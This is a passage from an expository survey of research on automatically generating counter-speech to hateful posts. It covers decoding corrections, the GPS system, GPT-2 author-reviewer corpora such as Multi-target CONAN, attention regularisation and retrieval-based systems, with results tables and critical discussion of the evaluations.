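The penalty for common replies that underlies Qian's backward term directly lowers the template's score. Li and colleagues call the resulting score, log p(r|c) − λ log p(r), a mutual-information objective. With λ = 1, it is the logarithm of p(r|c)/p(r), the factor by which knowing the post c changes the probability of the reply r.

Here is an invented example. After a certain post, a template has a probability of 0.20. It has the same probability after every other post, so p(r) is also 0.20. The remaining 80% is spread over about 27 specific replies with 0.03 each. One of these rarely fits other posts, and its overall probability is 0.0003. On likelihood alone, the template beats it by nearly seven to one. The two scores are equal when:

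log 0.20 − λ log 0.20 = log 0.03 − λ log 0.0003

λ = log(0.20/0.03) / log(0.20/0.0003) = 1.90/6.50 ≈ 0.29

Above that value, the specific reply scores higher. The table extends the same example with a garbled reply, which the model gives a probability of 0.0001 after this post and one in a billion overall.

| Reply | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | −1.61 | −1.29 | −1.13 | −0.80 |
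| Specific | −3.51 | −1.88 | −1.07 | 0.55 |
| Garbled | −9.21 | −5.07 | −2.99 | 1.15 |

At λ = 0.5 the garbled reply ranks first. It overtakes the specific reply at about 0.45, so in this example the correction works only for weights between 0.29 and 0.45. The penalty applies to everything common, including good grammar. An irrelevant reply can also rank first if it is rare enough.

In theory this should not happen while λ is below 1, because an ungrammatical sentence should be about as improbable after the post as it is anywhere else. Li and colleagues found that in practice the model gave some ungrammatical replies too high a probability after the post, so they were selected. One remedy was to apply the penalty only to the first few words, since the opening largely determines the rest of a sentence and the ungrammatical stretches tended to come late. The other was to have the ordinary model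 write a long list of complete replies, using a beam search with 200 beams, and re-rank them with the backward probability. The listed replies are mostly grammatical, but re-ranking can only choose from the list. On the film data, penalising the first words raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, while re-ranking raised it only to 1.44, which Li and colleagues attribute to lists full of stock replies.

Zhu and Bhat tried the backward version of the mutual-information correction on counter-speech, and it did poorly. Annotators compared four systems' replies to 100 posts from CONAN and marked the most relevant reply to each post, with ties allowed. They marked the mutual-information system's reply in 8% of cases and the plain encoder-decoder model's in 22%. On Reddit and Gab, the two systems' replies were about equally relevant. The correction made replies more varied on all three corpora, but only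 slightly on CONAN.

One of its replies was to a post asking what the point was of listening to Muslim women. The reply began "That is influential figures of Baroness Sayeeda Warsi, Malala Yousafzai" and ended by offering to list more "brilliantly smart Muslim women". The names answer the post, and no template would have produced them, but the sentence is too ungrammatical to publish.

Jiang and de Rijke had already objected that the method needs an extra network, a slow beam search and weights that the model does not learn from the training data. Later versions avoid the first two. In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026), Ding, Li and colleagues apply the subtraction one word at a time to current models such as Qwen3-8B. They run the model once on an empty context to get each word's general score, then favour words that score higher in the actual context. This needs no second network and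 adds almost no running time. They found that the best weight depends on the task, so it must still be set by trial. They tested the method on encyclopedia text, factual questions and mathematics, but not on counter-speech.

### Generate, Prune, Select

Zhu and Bhat's system, GPS, uses three modules, instead of a single network, to produce replies that are varied, grammatical and relevant.

The first module, Generate, builds a pool of candidate replies without using the posts. It starts with the human replies in the training data and adds more from a small variational auto-encoder with two encoder layers and two decoder layers. The auto-encoder learns to reproduce the human replies, then generates new sentences from random points in its latent space. Zhu and Bhat generated 30,000 candidates each for CONAN and Reddit and 40,000 for Gab.

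Many of these sentences are ungrammatical, so the second module, Prune, filters them with a classifier. Zhu and Bhat built it by fine-tuning BERT, a pre-trained model for reading text, on 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications labeled for grammaticality. The classifier discarded about half of the CONAN candidates and more than a third of the others.

**Select.** The third module turns the post and every remaining candidate into vectors, using a pre-trained model, and returns the candidate whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the post's (the highest cosine similarity). Posts and replies differ in kind, however, so a good reply need not lie near its post. Zhu and Bhat therefore trained a linear mapping that moves the reply vectors towards the vectors of the posts they answer:

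e′ = (W + B·I) e

Here *e* is the vector of a reply, *I* is the identity matrix, and training adjusts *W* and *B* to maximise the total similarity between each post and its own replies. The usual alternative is a classifier that learns to tell real post-reply pairs from random ones. The researchers expected it to do badly because a random reply from the corpus is often a good answer, so the classifier would learn from mislabelled examples.

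This design removes the frequency effect from the choice of reply, so a sentence that the generator produces a thousand times has no advantage over one it produces once. But the mapping is trained only on true pairs, so nothing directly penalises a reply that lies fairly close to every post.

Zhu and Bhat compared GPS with the plain encoder-decoder model, the mutual-information system, BART and SpaceFusion on English CONAN and Qian's two corpora. BART is a pre-trained encoder-decoder model with 139 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on the same pairs. SpaceFusion was designed to produce replies that are both varied and relevant, but on CONAN it gave almost the same output to every post. Its designers had trained it on at least 200,000 conversations, so the counter-speech corpora were probably too small for it. Zhu and Bhat left it out of the human evaluation.

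Two annotators judged the other four. The figures are the share of comparisons in which a system was the best or tied for best.

| | Encoder-decoder | Mutual information | BART | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN: variety | 50% | 55% | 40% | 80% |
| CONAN: relevance | 22% | 8% | 73% | 83% |
| CONAN: language | 6% | 2% | 65% | 66% |
| Reddit: variety | 25% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Reddit: relevance | 23% | 23% | 47% | 58% |
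| Reddit: language | 38% | 35% | 51% | 48% |
| Gab: variety | 35% | 55% | 10% | 80% |
| Gab: relevance | 36% | 34% | 42% | 47% |
| Gab: language | 31% | 27% | 35% | 36% |

GPS clearly improves variety, but it leads BART in relevance by only 5 to 11 points. BART's replies on Reddit illustrate the original problem, since they were fluent and often relevant but never the most varied. The annotators judged variety on groups of ten replies, so 100 posts give just ten groups per corpus, and they agreed only moderately (0.50 for variety, 0.46 for relevance and 0.36 for language).

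Zhu and Bhat also replaced or removed one module at a time. Using BART as the generator hardly changed the results. Removing the grammar filter made the replies slightly more varied, but less relevant and less well written. Simpler selection methods, such as matching words or comparing the vectors without the mapping, gave less relevant replies. The improvement therefore seems to come from separating generation from selection, with the choice of generator mattering little.

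The automatic scores are harder to trust, above all on CONAN. Zhu and Bhat split the data at random by pair, with 70% for training and 15% for testing. Each English reply in CONAN occurs three times because the posts were paraphrased. The chance that neither of the other two copies of a test reply is in the training set is about 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so about 91% of the human replies in the CONAN test set were also in the training data, word for word. This overlap helps any system that reuses training replies, and GPS starts with a pool of them. The scores fit this explanation. GPS has a BLEU score, based on sequences of one and two words, of 7.1 on CONAN against BART's 3.9, but its lead is smaller on Reddit (8.1 to 7.8) and Gab (7.6 to 6.9).

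GPS has its largest and most consistent lead on BM25, a search-engine formula that gives a higher score to a reply that shares words with the post, especially rare ones. On CONAN, GPS scores 5.43 and the next best system scores 2.66. Shared words are a sign of relevance, but they are easy to produce. GPS's reply to the sexist insult mentioned earlier repeated the word and asked the author to refrain from using it. That reply is on topic, unlike the encoder-decoder model's, but it would fit any post with the same insult.

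Some GPS replies fit the post better. For the post about listening to Muslim women, GPS chose a reply saying that they "could broaden and enlighten your view of the world", which answers the post's question. Another post demanded punishment for all Muslims after an attack. GPS gave the fair answer that "You cannot blame all people for actions of a few", but added that banning something altogether solves nothing, although the post had not proposed a ban. This reply matches a human one from CONAN except for a missing "the". The selection step found a reply about the right group and roughly the right claim, but it couldn't remove the sentence written for another post.

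The grammar filter has limits too. Zhu and Bhat's diagram of the system shows the filter passing a candidate that begins "muslims have the good to the right to build with any other countries".

The most serious limit is the pool of candidate replies. If no training reply deals with a claim, the generator is unlikely to produce a good answer to it, and the selector can only return the closest candidate. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HW-TSC at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, argue that methods of this kind perform much worse when labelled pairs are scarce, as they are in most languages. They still chose among candidates, but had GPT-4o-mini, a chat model, write 20 replies to each post from a prompt with examples. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) uses a similar method called "Prompt and Select". Both methods generate their candidates in response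 to the post, unlike GPS.

Lyu and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the selector. They tried two for English. The first, a scoring model they had trained partly on overlap with human replies, raised ROUGE-L from 40.4 to 46.6. The second ran a tournament in which an LLM judge (a language model that rates text) decided each match between candidates. It raised that judge's score from 1,635 to 2,088, but ROUGE-L fell to 33.6. Each selector improved the measure it had used to choose, so neither result is good evidence that people would find the chosen replies more specific.

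## 2020 to 2023: fine-tuning pre-trained models on CONAN corpora

From 2020 to 2023, researchers usually built counter-speech systems by fine-tuning pre-trained models, which could already generate fluent English. Much of the work came from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, which also used its models to draft new training corpora.

### GPT-2 and the network trained from scratch

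In 2020, Tekiroğlu and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a six-layer network trained from scratch. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the CONAN pairs for only 3,600 steps of about 1,000 tokens each, and generated replies from both models by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

| | From scratch | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Repetition rate | 4.89 | 3.23 |
| BLEU (from 0 to 1) | 0.569 | 0.316 |
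| BERTScore | 0.457 | 0.445 |

The network trained from scratch mostly reproduced replies from its training data. Its novelty score was 0.10, which means that, on average, its reply and the nearest training reply had 90% of their distinct words in common.

The BLEU scores seem to favour that network because the test gave higher scores to replies copied from the training data, much as Zhu and Bhat's random split of CONAN did. The 1,288 test posts were paraphrases of training posts and kept the original replies, so every reference reply was in the training data word for word, and GPT-2 scored lower because it wrote new ones.

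GPT-2's output was also more varied than the scratch-trained network's when both were trained on Qian's crowd-written replies. But its repetition rate on that corpus was 5.89, higher than the scratch-trained network's rate on CONAN, so the choice of corpus mattered at least as much as pre-training. After training on the crowd-written replies, GPT-2 still produced replies asking people to "refrain from using derogatory terms".

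A new reply can also be wrong. For a post in the CONAN test set that called for burning the Koran, GPT-2 generated a reply saying that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits book burning, with an invented quotation about everyone's right to "book his escape from cruelty". Another of its replies to the same post praised the Koran and ended with "Glad you like it!", although the post was hostile to the book.

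### Letting the model write and people correct

Tekiroğlu and colleagues didn't intend to publish such replies directly. They wanted drafts that experts could correct faster than they could write, and they set up an "author-reviewer" procedure:

1. GPT-2, the author, writes pairs. It can supply the posts as well, because it continues with new ones after finishing a reply.
2. Reviewers, either people or a classifier, filter out bad pairs.
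3. NGO operators accept, correct or discard each remaining pair.

GPT-2 generated 2,700 pairs of hate speech and counter-speech. Two non-expert reviewers scored each pair from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good). Only 10% of the pairs got at least a 2 from both reviewers, and 62% got a 0 from at least one. Five operators then worked through samples that had been filtered to different degrees.

| What the operators received | Operator time per pair | Pairs they kept | Repetition rate | Novelty |
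|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 480 s | – | 2.72 | – |
| Unfiltered pairs | 76 s | 45% | 3.56 | 0.73 |
| Pairs with at least a 1 from both reviewers | 72 s | 54% | 4.31 | 0.70 |
| Pairs that passed the classifier | 68 s | 63% | 4.48 | 0.68 |
| Pairs with at least a 2 from both reviewers | 49 s | 72% | 5.70 | 0.65 |

Nearly all the time saved comes from giving the operator a draft. Strict filtering saves the operator another 27 seconds, but reviewers spent nearly 12 minutes finding each pair that passed, because they had to score ten pairs twice at about 35 seconds per score. That is longer than the 480 seconds an operator needs to write a reply by hand, a figure that comes from the original CONAN sessions, which had different operators.

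Strict filtering also made the replies more repetitive. When Tekiroğlu and colleagues read the pairs that had passed, they found many more replies like "This is not true", because reviewers agree most easily on generic replies. Suppose each reviewer approves 60% of generic replies and 30% of specific ones. A generic reply is then twice as likely as a specific one to pass a single reviewer, and four times as likely (36% against 9%) to pass two reviewers who judge independently.

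The published samples show how the strict filter and the classifier differ. For a post saying that Europe is civilised and Muslims should not stay there, the strict filter passed a question about how anyone could say that of 1.6 billion people. The classifier passed a reply about Muslims' role in European institutions and politics since the Middle Ages. An unfiltered reply agreed that Europe was civilised and added that "Muslims cannot excel at anything", so some filtering is necessary.

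The classifier was fine-tuned from ALBERT, a pre-trained model for reading text, and could develop the same bias. Versions with very high precision, meaning that nearly every pair they passed was good, tended to favour replies like "Evidence please?" The researchers therefore chose the version that best balanced precision with the share of good pairs it passed.

### Multi-target CONAN

CONAN covers only hatred of Muslims. In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) turned the author-reviewer procedure into a loop to cover other groups. They began with 880 pairs written by 20 experts from two NGOs and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. Three student interns, trained for two weeks with NGO guidelines and expert examples, then corrected the model's output until they had about 500 acceptable pairs. The researchers added these to the training data, fine-tuned GPT-2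 afresh on the whole collection, and started the next round. After four rounds they had 3,000 pairs.

The "editing effort" in the table is roughly the number of changes per word. Machine translation researchers treat values above 0.4 as a sign that rewriting from scratch would be as quick as editing.

| | Round 1 | Round 4 | Four later variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs discarded | 63% | 39% | 30–42% |
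| Pairs accepted unchanged | 1.5% | 10.9% | 3.3–6.4% |
| Editing effort | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.31–0.37 |
| Repetition rate | 3.75 | 7.96 | 5.47–5.99 |
| Novelty | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73–0.76 |

As the loop became more efficient, its output became more repetitive. The pairs that needed no correction were shorter than the others and often formulaic, with replies such as "It's unfair to say this about an entire religion". These pairs then became training data for the next model. By round 4, more than half of the pairs concerned Muslims, while pairs about Jews, migrants and disabled people had become rarer. The repetition came mainly from the posts, whose repetition rate rose from 6.5 to 15.6, while the rate for the replies rose from 2.4 to 5.7.

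Fanton and colleagues then tried four variants side by side, each for another 500 pairs:

- starting the model off with short statements of stereotypes from a corpus of offensive posts;
- putting the name of the target group into the marker before each post;
- fine-tuning GPT-2 on 128,178 pairs of claims and objections from the debating site Kialo before the counter-speech pairs;
- combining all three.

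All four variants reduced repetition and restored the balance between groups, but reviewers had to correct more of the pairs. The Kialo variant had the lowest repetition rate. But training on arguments can't replace training on counter-speech. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned only on Kialo arguments generated a reply that suggested converting Jews instead of killing them.

The finished corpus, Multi-target CONAN, has 5,003 pairs. Muslims are the target in 1,335 of them, migrants in 957, women in 662, LGBT+ people in 617, Jews in 594, people of colour in 352 and disabled people in 220, with 266 pairs on other targets.

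The corrections sometimes supplied the argument that the model had missed. One generated post blamed Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and GPT-2's reply defended Jews by blaming Muslims instead. The reviewer changed "Muslims" to "al Qaeda extremists". Another generated post called every Muslim a potential terrorist, and GPT-2 generated a reply about preferring to call people "what they are: people". The reviewer added "not potential terrorists" so that the reply addressed the post's claim.

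### Dialogues

All these corpora stop after the first reply, though arguments on social media often continue. Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*, asked two experienced NGO operators to write 222 dialogues of four, six or eight turns between an operator and a hostile user. The operators found it frustrating to write the same hateful content over and over. The researchers then produced more dialogues with 19 semi-automatic methods, and trained annotators corrected them.

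| Method | Editing effort | Turns deleted | Repetition rate after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining pairs from Multi-target CONAN | 0.18 | 12% | 5.4 |
| Paraphrasing the replies in existing dialogues | 0.36 | not allowed | 3.6 |
| Generating whole dialogues | 0.45 | 41% | 6.4 |

Joining pairs of hateful posts and replies into dialogues worked best when each new hateful post shared keywords with the reply before it. Annotators deleted 8% of the turns in these dialogues, compared with 12% for pairs joined at random and 21% when the researchers matched hateful posts with one another. In the dialogues made by matching hateful posts, the user often repeated the same accusation, whatever the operator had answered.

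The researchers fine-tuned two models to generate whole dialogues: DialoGPT, an extension of GPT-2 for conversation, and T5, an encoder-decoder model. Annotators found T5's dialogues better structured than DialoGPT's, but vaguer and more stereotyped. The resulting corpus, DialoCONAN, has 3,059 dialogues with 16,625 turns and covers six target groups.

### Five models and four decoding methods

With Multi-target CONAN, researchers could also compare models on varied data. In 2022 Tekiroğlu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, DialoGPT, T5, BART and BERT. Because BERT is designed to read text rather than generate it, they used it as the starting point for an encoder-decoder model. They trained on 4,003 pairs and tested on 500, and no post appeared in both sets.

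Each model generated five replies to every test post with each of four decoding methods: beam search, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling, and a combination of top-k and nucleus. For each post, a program selected whichever of a model's 20 replies was closest to the human reference. Two trained annotators rated the selected replies to 200 posts for specificity and suitability, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Suitability covered how well a reply related to the post and followed NGO guidelines. The annotators also marked every reply they would be willing to edit and use.

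| Model | Suitability | Specificity | Would use | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 3.79 | 2.55 | 84% | 20.7 |
| GPT-2 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 80% | 7.7 |
| DialoGPT | 3.39 | 2.76 | 77% | 8.2 |
| BERT | 3.14 | 2.65 | 72% | 24.7 |
| T5 | 2.87 | 2.40 | 64% | 8.5 |

No model reached the middle of the scale for specificity. Selection probably raised every model's ratings, because the best of 20 replies was picked using a reference, which an operator answering a new post would not have. BART was rated highest for suitability but was very repetitive. BERT wrote "they are our brothers and sisters" about one target group after another.

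Tekiroğlu and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and DialoGPT, which generate text from left to right without a separate encoder, are best suited to generating counter-speech. GPT-2 had an advantage because an earlier GPT-2 model had drafted much of the corpus. They addressed this by noting that DialoGPT, which was pre-trained on different text, also did well. That supports their conclusion, but DialoGPT is an extension of GPT-2, so the two results aren't fully independent.

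The decoding method made more difference than the model. These are the results for GPT-2 alone, with about 50 rated replies for each method:

| Decoding | Suitability | Specificity | Would use | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.31 | 2.50 | 88% | 23.1 |
| Top-k and nucleus combined | 3.49 | 2.80 | 83% | 6.6 |
| Nucleus | 3.44 | 3.06 | 74% | 6.2 |
| Top-k | 3.04 | 3.15 | 73% | 4.8 |

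Suitability falls and specificity rises with each row. A vague, polite reply breaks no guideline and suits most posts reasonably well. Sampling can pick less probable words, which introduce specific arguments as well as mistakes. For example, BART with top-k sampling generated a reply that opened with the claim that most Muslims are peaceful, followed by the question "How can you say this about a religion that promotes terror and war?"

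The better decoding method depends on who uses the replies. The annotators were willing to use more of the beam-search replies, but when they had to choose the best reply to each post, they picked 33% of GPT-2's nucleus-sampling replies and 28% of its beam-search replies. An operator who edits every draft can repair a flawed argument, and may prefer that to a safe reply with no argument.

A language model can make some of the corrections that human editors make to generated counter-speech. Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 to edit replies, using GPT-2's original drafts for Multi-target CONAN and the corrected versions. They tested it on replies that GPT-2 had generated with top-k sampling, choosing the 50 that the editing model changed most. Annotators preferred the edited version in 37% of comparisons and the original in 19%, and had no preference in the rest.

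### Groups missing from the training data

New targets of hate keep appearing, so a useful model must also answer posts about groups absent from its training data. Tekiroğlu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 five times, each time leaving out all pairs about one group, and tested it on 600 posts about that group. ROUGE-L fell from 0.196 in the main comparison to between 0.160 and 0.176. The replies scored higher on novelty, but novelty only measures difference from the training data, so a reply about the wrong thing would also score higher.

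The overlap scores were highest when women or Muslims were left out of the training data. Tekiroğlu and colleagues attribute this to a related group that remained in the data: LGBT+ people for women, since both concern gender, and Jews for Muslims, since both are religious groups. However, the relation should help in both directions, and the scores were lowest for LGBT+ people and Jews, although women and Muslims were then in the training data. By the novelty measure, the replies about Muslims also differed from those about Jews (0.761) almost as much as from those about migrants (0.764). With only five groups, other explanations are possible. For example, replies about Muslims may be more uniform and therefore easier to match.

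### Spreading the model's attention

Bonaldi's doctoral thesis *Machines Against Rage* (2025), which covers much of this work, lists vague replies among the major weaknesses that the 2022 comparison revealed. One proposed cause is that a fine-tuned model relies too heavily on a few words from its training data, especially the names of groups. A model that reacts mainly to the word "migrants" will write a reply that fits any post about migrants.

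Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023), in *Weigh Your Own Words*, tested this idea by changing the model's attention. In GPT-2, attention controls how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one. At position *i*, the model gives every word *j* up to that point a weight a_ij, and the weights add up to 1. Entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

H_i = −(a_i1 log a_i1 + a_i2 log a_i2 + …)

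In the post "Migrants steal our jobs", if "Migrants" has a weight of 0.7 and the other three words 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94. With equal weights of 0.25, it is 1.39, the maximum for four words.

In 200 posts with GPT-2 replies that people had already rated, words for a group or a stereotype received more attention from the model than other words did (0.013 on average, against 0.008). Replies written with more evenly spread attention tended to have higher specificity ratings, with a correlation of 0.42. This doesn't establish that spreading attention makes replies more specific, since discussing several parts of a post might itself spread the model's attention.

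They then fine-tuned GPT-2 with two different additions to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. **Entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR)** rewards an even spread:

loss = word loss − α × average H

The word loss is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the next word the human wrote, and α sets the strength of the reward. EAR treats all words alike, including "the" and "of".

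**Kullback-Leibler attention regularisation (KLAR)** instead pulls the weights towards a chosen target distribution *t*:

loss = word loss + α × average KL(a ‖ t)

KL divergence measures how far the attention weights are from the target. The target gives a fixed share of attention, 40% in the tests, to words on a hand-made list of group names and stereotype terms, such as "steal" and "job" for migrants. The listed words split this share equally, so a stereotype term gets as much weight as a group name. The remaining words split the other 60% equally. In a ten-word text with two listed words, those two would each get 0.2 and the other eight would each get 0.075.

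The researchers generated the replies with beam search and contrastive search, which chooses among the most probable words but penalises those too similar to the text so far. Seven annotators rated the replies. The table gives specificity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Target group and decoding | No regularisation | EAR | KLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, contrastive search | 2.62 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
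| In training, beam search | 2.60 | 2.62 | 2.52 |
| Not in training, contrastive search | 2.18 | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Not in training, beam search | 2.10 | 2.29 | 2.13 |

Regularisation did not improve specificity for groups in the training data, and sometimes reduced it. It improved specificity for unseen groups, but the largest gain, 0.19, was less than half of what the model lost when the group was missing from the training data. The repetition rate rose in all eight comparisons with the unregularised model. Annotators ranked a regularised model first for overall quality in all four settings, though by small margins. Over-reliance on group names may therefore explain part of the difficulty with unseen groups, but it doesn't explain why replies about groups in the training data are so vague.

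The published examples also raise doubts about what the ratings measure. One post complained that migrants can become citizens after five years without a valid permit, and that this destroys the welfare state. The unregularised model generated the reply that migrants are "just people trying to make a better life for themselves". The EAR model's reply was about the European Convention on Human Rights and the right to private and family life. Bonaldi and colleagues present the EAR reply as more specific, and it does have more content, but it doesn't address citizenship or welfare. The KLAR model's reply was much closer to the claim, because it questioned whether making people apply for citizenship could destroy the welfare state. KLAR's reply to "Migrants steal our jobs", however, was that this did not mean they were stealing "our culture", which concedes the original accusation.

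### Basque and Spanish

Few languages have a corpus of expert replies. In *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation*, Bengoetxea, Chung and colleagues (2024) created one called CONAN-EUS. They ran all 6,654 English pairs of the original CONAN through Google's translation service, and professional translators corrected the results. The translators changed 89% of the distinct replies in Basque but only 16% in Spanish. The researchers then used the corpus to fine-tune mT5, a version of T5 pre-trained on text in 101 languages.

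Two annotators rated 20 replies from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The three figures in each cell are the ratings for relatedness to the post, specificity and grammar.

| Training pairs | Replies in Spanish | Replies in Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations | 2.30 / 2.50 / 3.78 | 2.33 / 2.20 / 3.75 |
| Corrected translations | 3.61 / 3.31 / 4.33 | 3.13 / 3.08 / 4.03 |
| English originals only | 3.20 / 2.90 / 4.08 | 1.85 / 1.53 / 4.43 |

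Correcting the translations improved relatedness and specificity more than grammar in both languages, although the corrections added no arguments. Errors in the training text may obscure the connection between a post and its reply, which would push the model towards generic replies. But the translators had changed few of the Spanish replies and each model had only 20 ratings, so some of the Spanish improvement may be due to chance.

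Training on English alone worked fairly well for Spanish. In Basque, which is unrelated to either language, it produced the most grammatical replies but the least relevant ones. For a post claiming that Muslims had committed every suicide bombing since 2000, the model generated a reply in good Basque saying that British Muslims give more to charity per head than other religious groups, so it was unclear what the problem with mosques was. The reply also included a placeholder for a link to the statistics, which the model had learned from the English data.

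## 2021 to 2025: training models to use facts, follow an intention or reach an outcome

From 2021, several teams argued that a specific reply to a hateful post needs something the post does not contain, and they built systems to supply facts, a tone, a kind of reply or a desired reaction. For example, one post in CONAN reads "Islam is a disease". An operator who answers it can look something up, decide whether to inform the author or make bystanders laugh, and guess how the author will react, whereas a model fine-tuned on pairs of posts and replies gets only those four words.

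Extra input can also weaken the advantage of templates, which are the most probable replies because specific replies split their probability among many alternatives. If the input contains a fact, *k*, the model estimates p(r|c, k) instead of p(r|c), and a reply that uses this fact can become the most probable.

Most of these systems date from before prompting became the main approach. In *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (2024), crowd workers rated counter-narratives on several aspects and already favoured chat models prompted without examples over earlier trained systems, although specificity could still be weak.

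### Retrieving facts before writing

Fine-tuned models could already produce replies that sounded factual, but the facts could be false. In response to "Muslims are invading our country", GPT-2 generated the claim that 16,938,000 Muslims lived in the UK in 2016, when the true figure was just above three million. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021) give this example in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech* and propose that a model should search for evidence before it writes.

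No corpus recorded the sources that operators had used, so the researchers worked backwards from CONAN and searched for text that resembled each human reply. The finished system answers a new post in five steps:

1. A program extracts key phrases from the post.
2. A six-layer network predicts which key phrases a good reply would contain. Its training data left out replies of fewer than ten words, which are usually too generic to search with.
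3. A search engine uses both sets of phrases to find 25 articles among 1.3 million news stories and 28,595 Wikipedia articles.
4. The system splits the articles into sentences and keeps the five that overlap most with the query, measured by ROUGE-L.
5. GPT-2, fine-tuned on posts, retrieved sentences and replies, writes the answer.

The second step is needed because a hateful post makes a poor search query. For "Islam is a disease", a search for "islam" and "disease" returned a sentence comparing religious extremism to an infection, which is closer to the post than to an answer. A search using phrases from the human reply returned the statement that disease does not discriminate on religious grounds. In a check of 48 pairs, annotators rated the relevance of the retrieved sentences at 3.46 out of 5 when the query came from the post and 3.77 when it came from both post and reply. Sentences retrieved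 using the reply alone scored only 2.30, because a reply like "Do you have any proof?" doesn't mention the topic.

A new post has no human reply, however, and the phrases the network predicted were a weak substitute. For the same post, it predicted "islamic law, god, christians", and the search returned a sentence about Christian populations in the Muslim world.

With retrieved sentences, GPT-2's repetition rate fell from 9.04 to 6.30 and its novelty rose from 0.69 to 0.74. ROUGE-L barely changed (0.100 to 0.103). The test posts were again paraphrases of training posts, paired with the same replies, so the overlap scores have the same weakness as in the 2020 comparison.

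The human evaluation used new material. An expert wrote replies to 50 anti-Muslim posts and 144 posts about other groups, using text that the researchers supplied. The models that use facts received the same text. Three operators from Stop Hate UK rated the output from 1 to 5. "Informativeness" here means how informative or specific a reply is.

| Model | Muslims: suitability | Muslims: informativeness | Other groups: suitability | Other groups: informativeness |
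|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, no facts | 2.65 | 2.25 | 1.47 | 2.09 |
| GPT-2, no facts | 2.67 | 2.16 | 2.26 | 1.92 |
| GPT-2 with facts | 3.02 | 2.35 | 2.51 | 2.29 |
| XNLG with facts | 1.43 | 3.88 | 1.88 | 4.10 |

Giving GPT-2 facts made its replies somewhat more specific, and the gain was larger for groups missing from the training data (0.37, against 0.19). Both scores are well below the middle of the scale. The operators split 1,164 replies among themselves, so each reply got only one rating. The test also did not include retrieval, so the complete system would probably do worse.

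In the test with automatically retrieved sentences, XNLG, another pre-trained model, took about 84% of its words from those sentences and copied them whether or not they answered the post. Its replies could therefore be informative without answering the post. It also made errors when copying. One source mentioned Hakim al-Mutairi, the secretary-general of a political party, but XNLG's reply called him "hamid al mutairi" and described his party as "extremist".

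Supplying facts helped GPT-2 most visibly where it had previously answered about the wrong group. For the post "Jews are Christ Killers", the version without facts wrote about peaceful Muslims, the only group in its training data. The version with facts wrote that "The Jewish people were not responsible for the death of Jesus". The supplied text was about a book in which Pope Benedict XVI argues this point from scripture. The reply answers the post's claim but mentions neither the book nor the argument.

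### RAUCG: facts without training pairs

In *RAUCG*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2023) wanted to use retrieved arguments without fine-tuning the generator on expert replies. They collected about 2,800 posts and 63,000 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. This structure helps the search because the comments under an opinion already oppose it.

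The system first finds the 30 forum posts whose stance is closest to that of the hateful post. It keeps ten of the comments on those posts, based on how close each comment is in meaning to the hateful post and on the stance of the forum post it answers. It then splits these comments into sentences and uses a language model to score how likely each sentence is to follow the hateful post and the words "However, I disagree." The ten most likely sentences go to the generator.

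The generator is GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, with an unusual decoding method. Ordinary decoding picks one word after another and never goes back. RAUCG starts with a draft based on the retrieved sentences and revises every position at once, 2,000 times. To make small revisions possible, it represents each position by a score for every word in the vocabulary instead of by one fixed word. Each revision tries to lower a quantity called the energy, which is in effect a weighted sum of three penalties:

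E(y) = λ₁ × (retrieved wording lost) + λ₂ × (failure to oppose the post) + λ₃ × (lack of fluency)

y ← y − η∇E(y) + noise

Here *y* stands for all the scores, ∇E(y) is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The noise keeps the search from settling too early. A classifier supplies the second penalty. Jiang and colleagues trained that classifier on CONAN, Qian's corpora and the 2021 corpus of replies with facts, so the system learns indirectly from human counter-speech, although they call the method unsupervised.

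Three researchers rated 200 samples. "Pertinence" is how directly a reply counters the central point of the post, from 0 to 5.

| System | Pertinence | Would use |
|---|---|---|
| Generate, Prune, Select (GPS) | 1.01 | 47% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 2.26 | 48% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 2.26 | 46% |
| GPT-2 XL with "However, I disagree", greedy choice | 3.14 | 41% |
| RAUCG | 3.32 | 48% |

RAUCG scores 1.06 points higher than the fine-tuned GPT-2 on specificity, but GPT-2 XL with a three-word prompt and no retrieval already scores 0.87 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the larger model and the prompt, and retrieval and the new decoding method together add 0.18. Retrieval and the decoding method also make replies more likely to oppose the post. The prompted model sometimes agreed with the post. When a post claimed that shaming fat people was for their own good, it generated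 a reply that shaming "is a very effective way to get people to change their behavior". A second classifier labeled 92.0% of RAUCG's replies as opposing the post, compared with 87.5% of the prompted model's.

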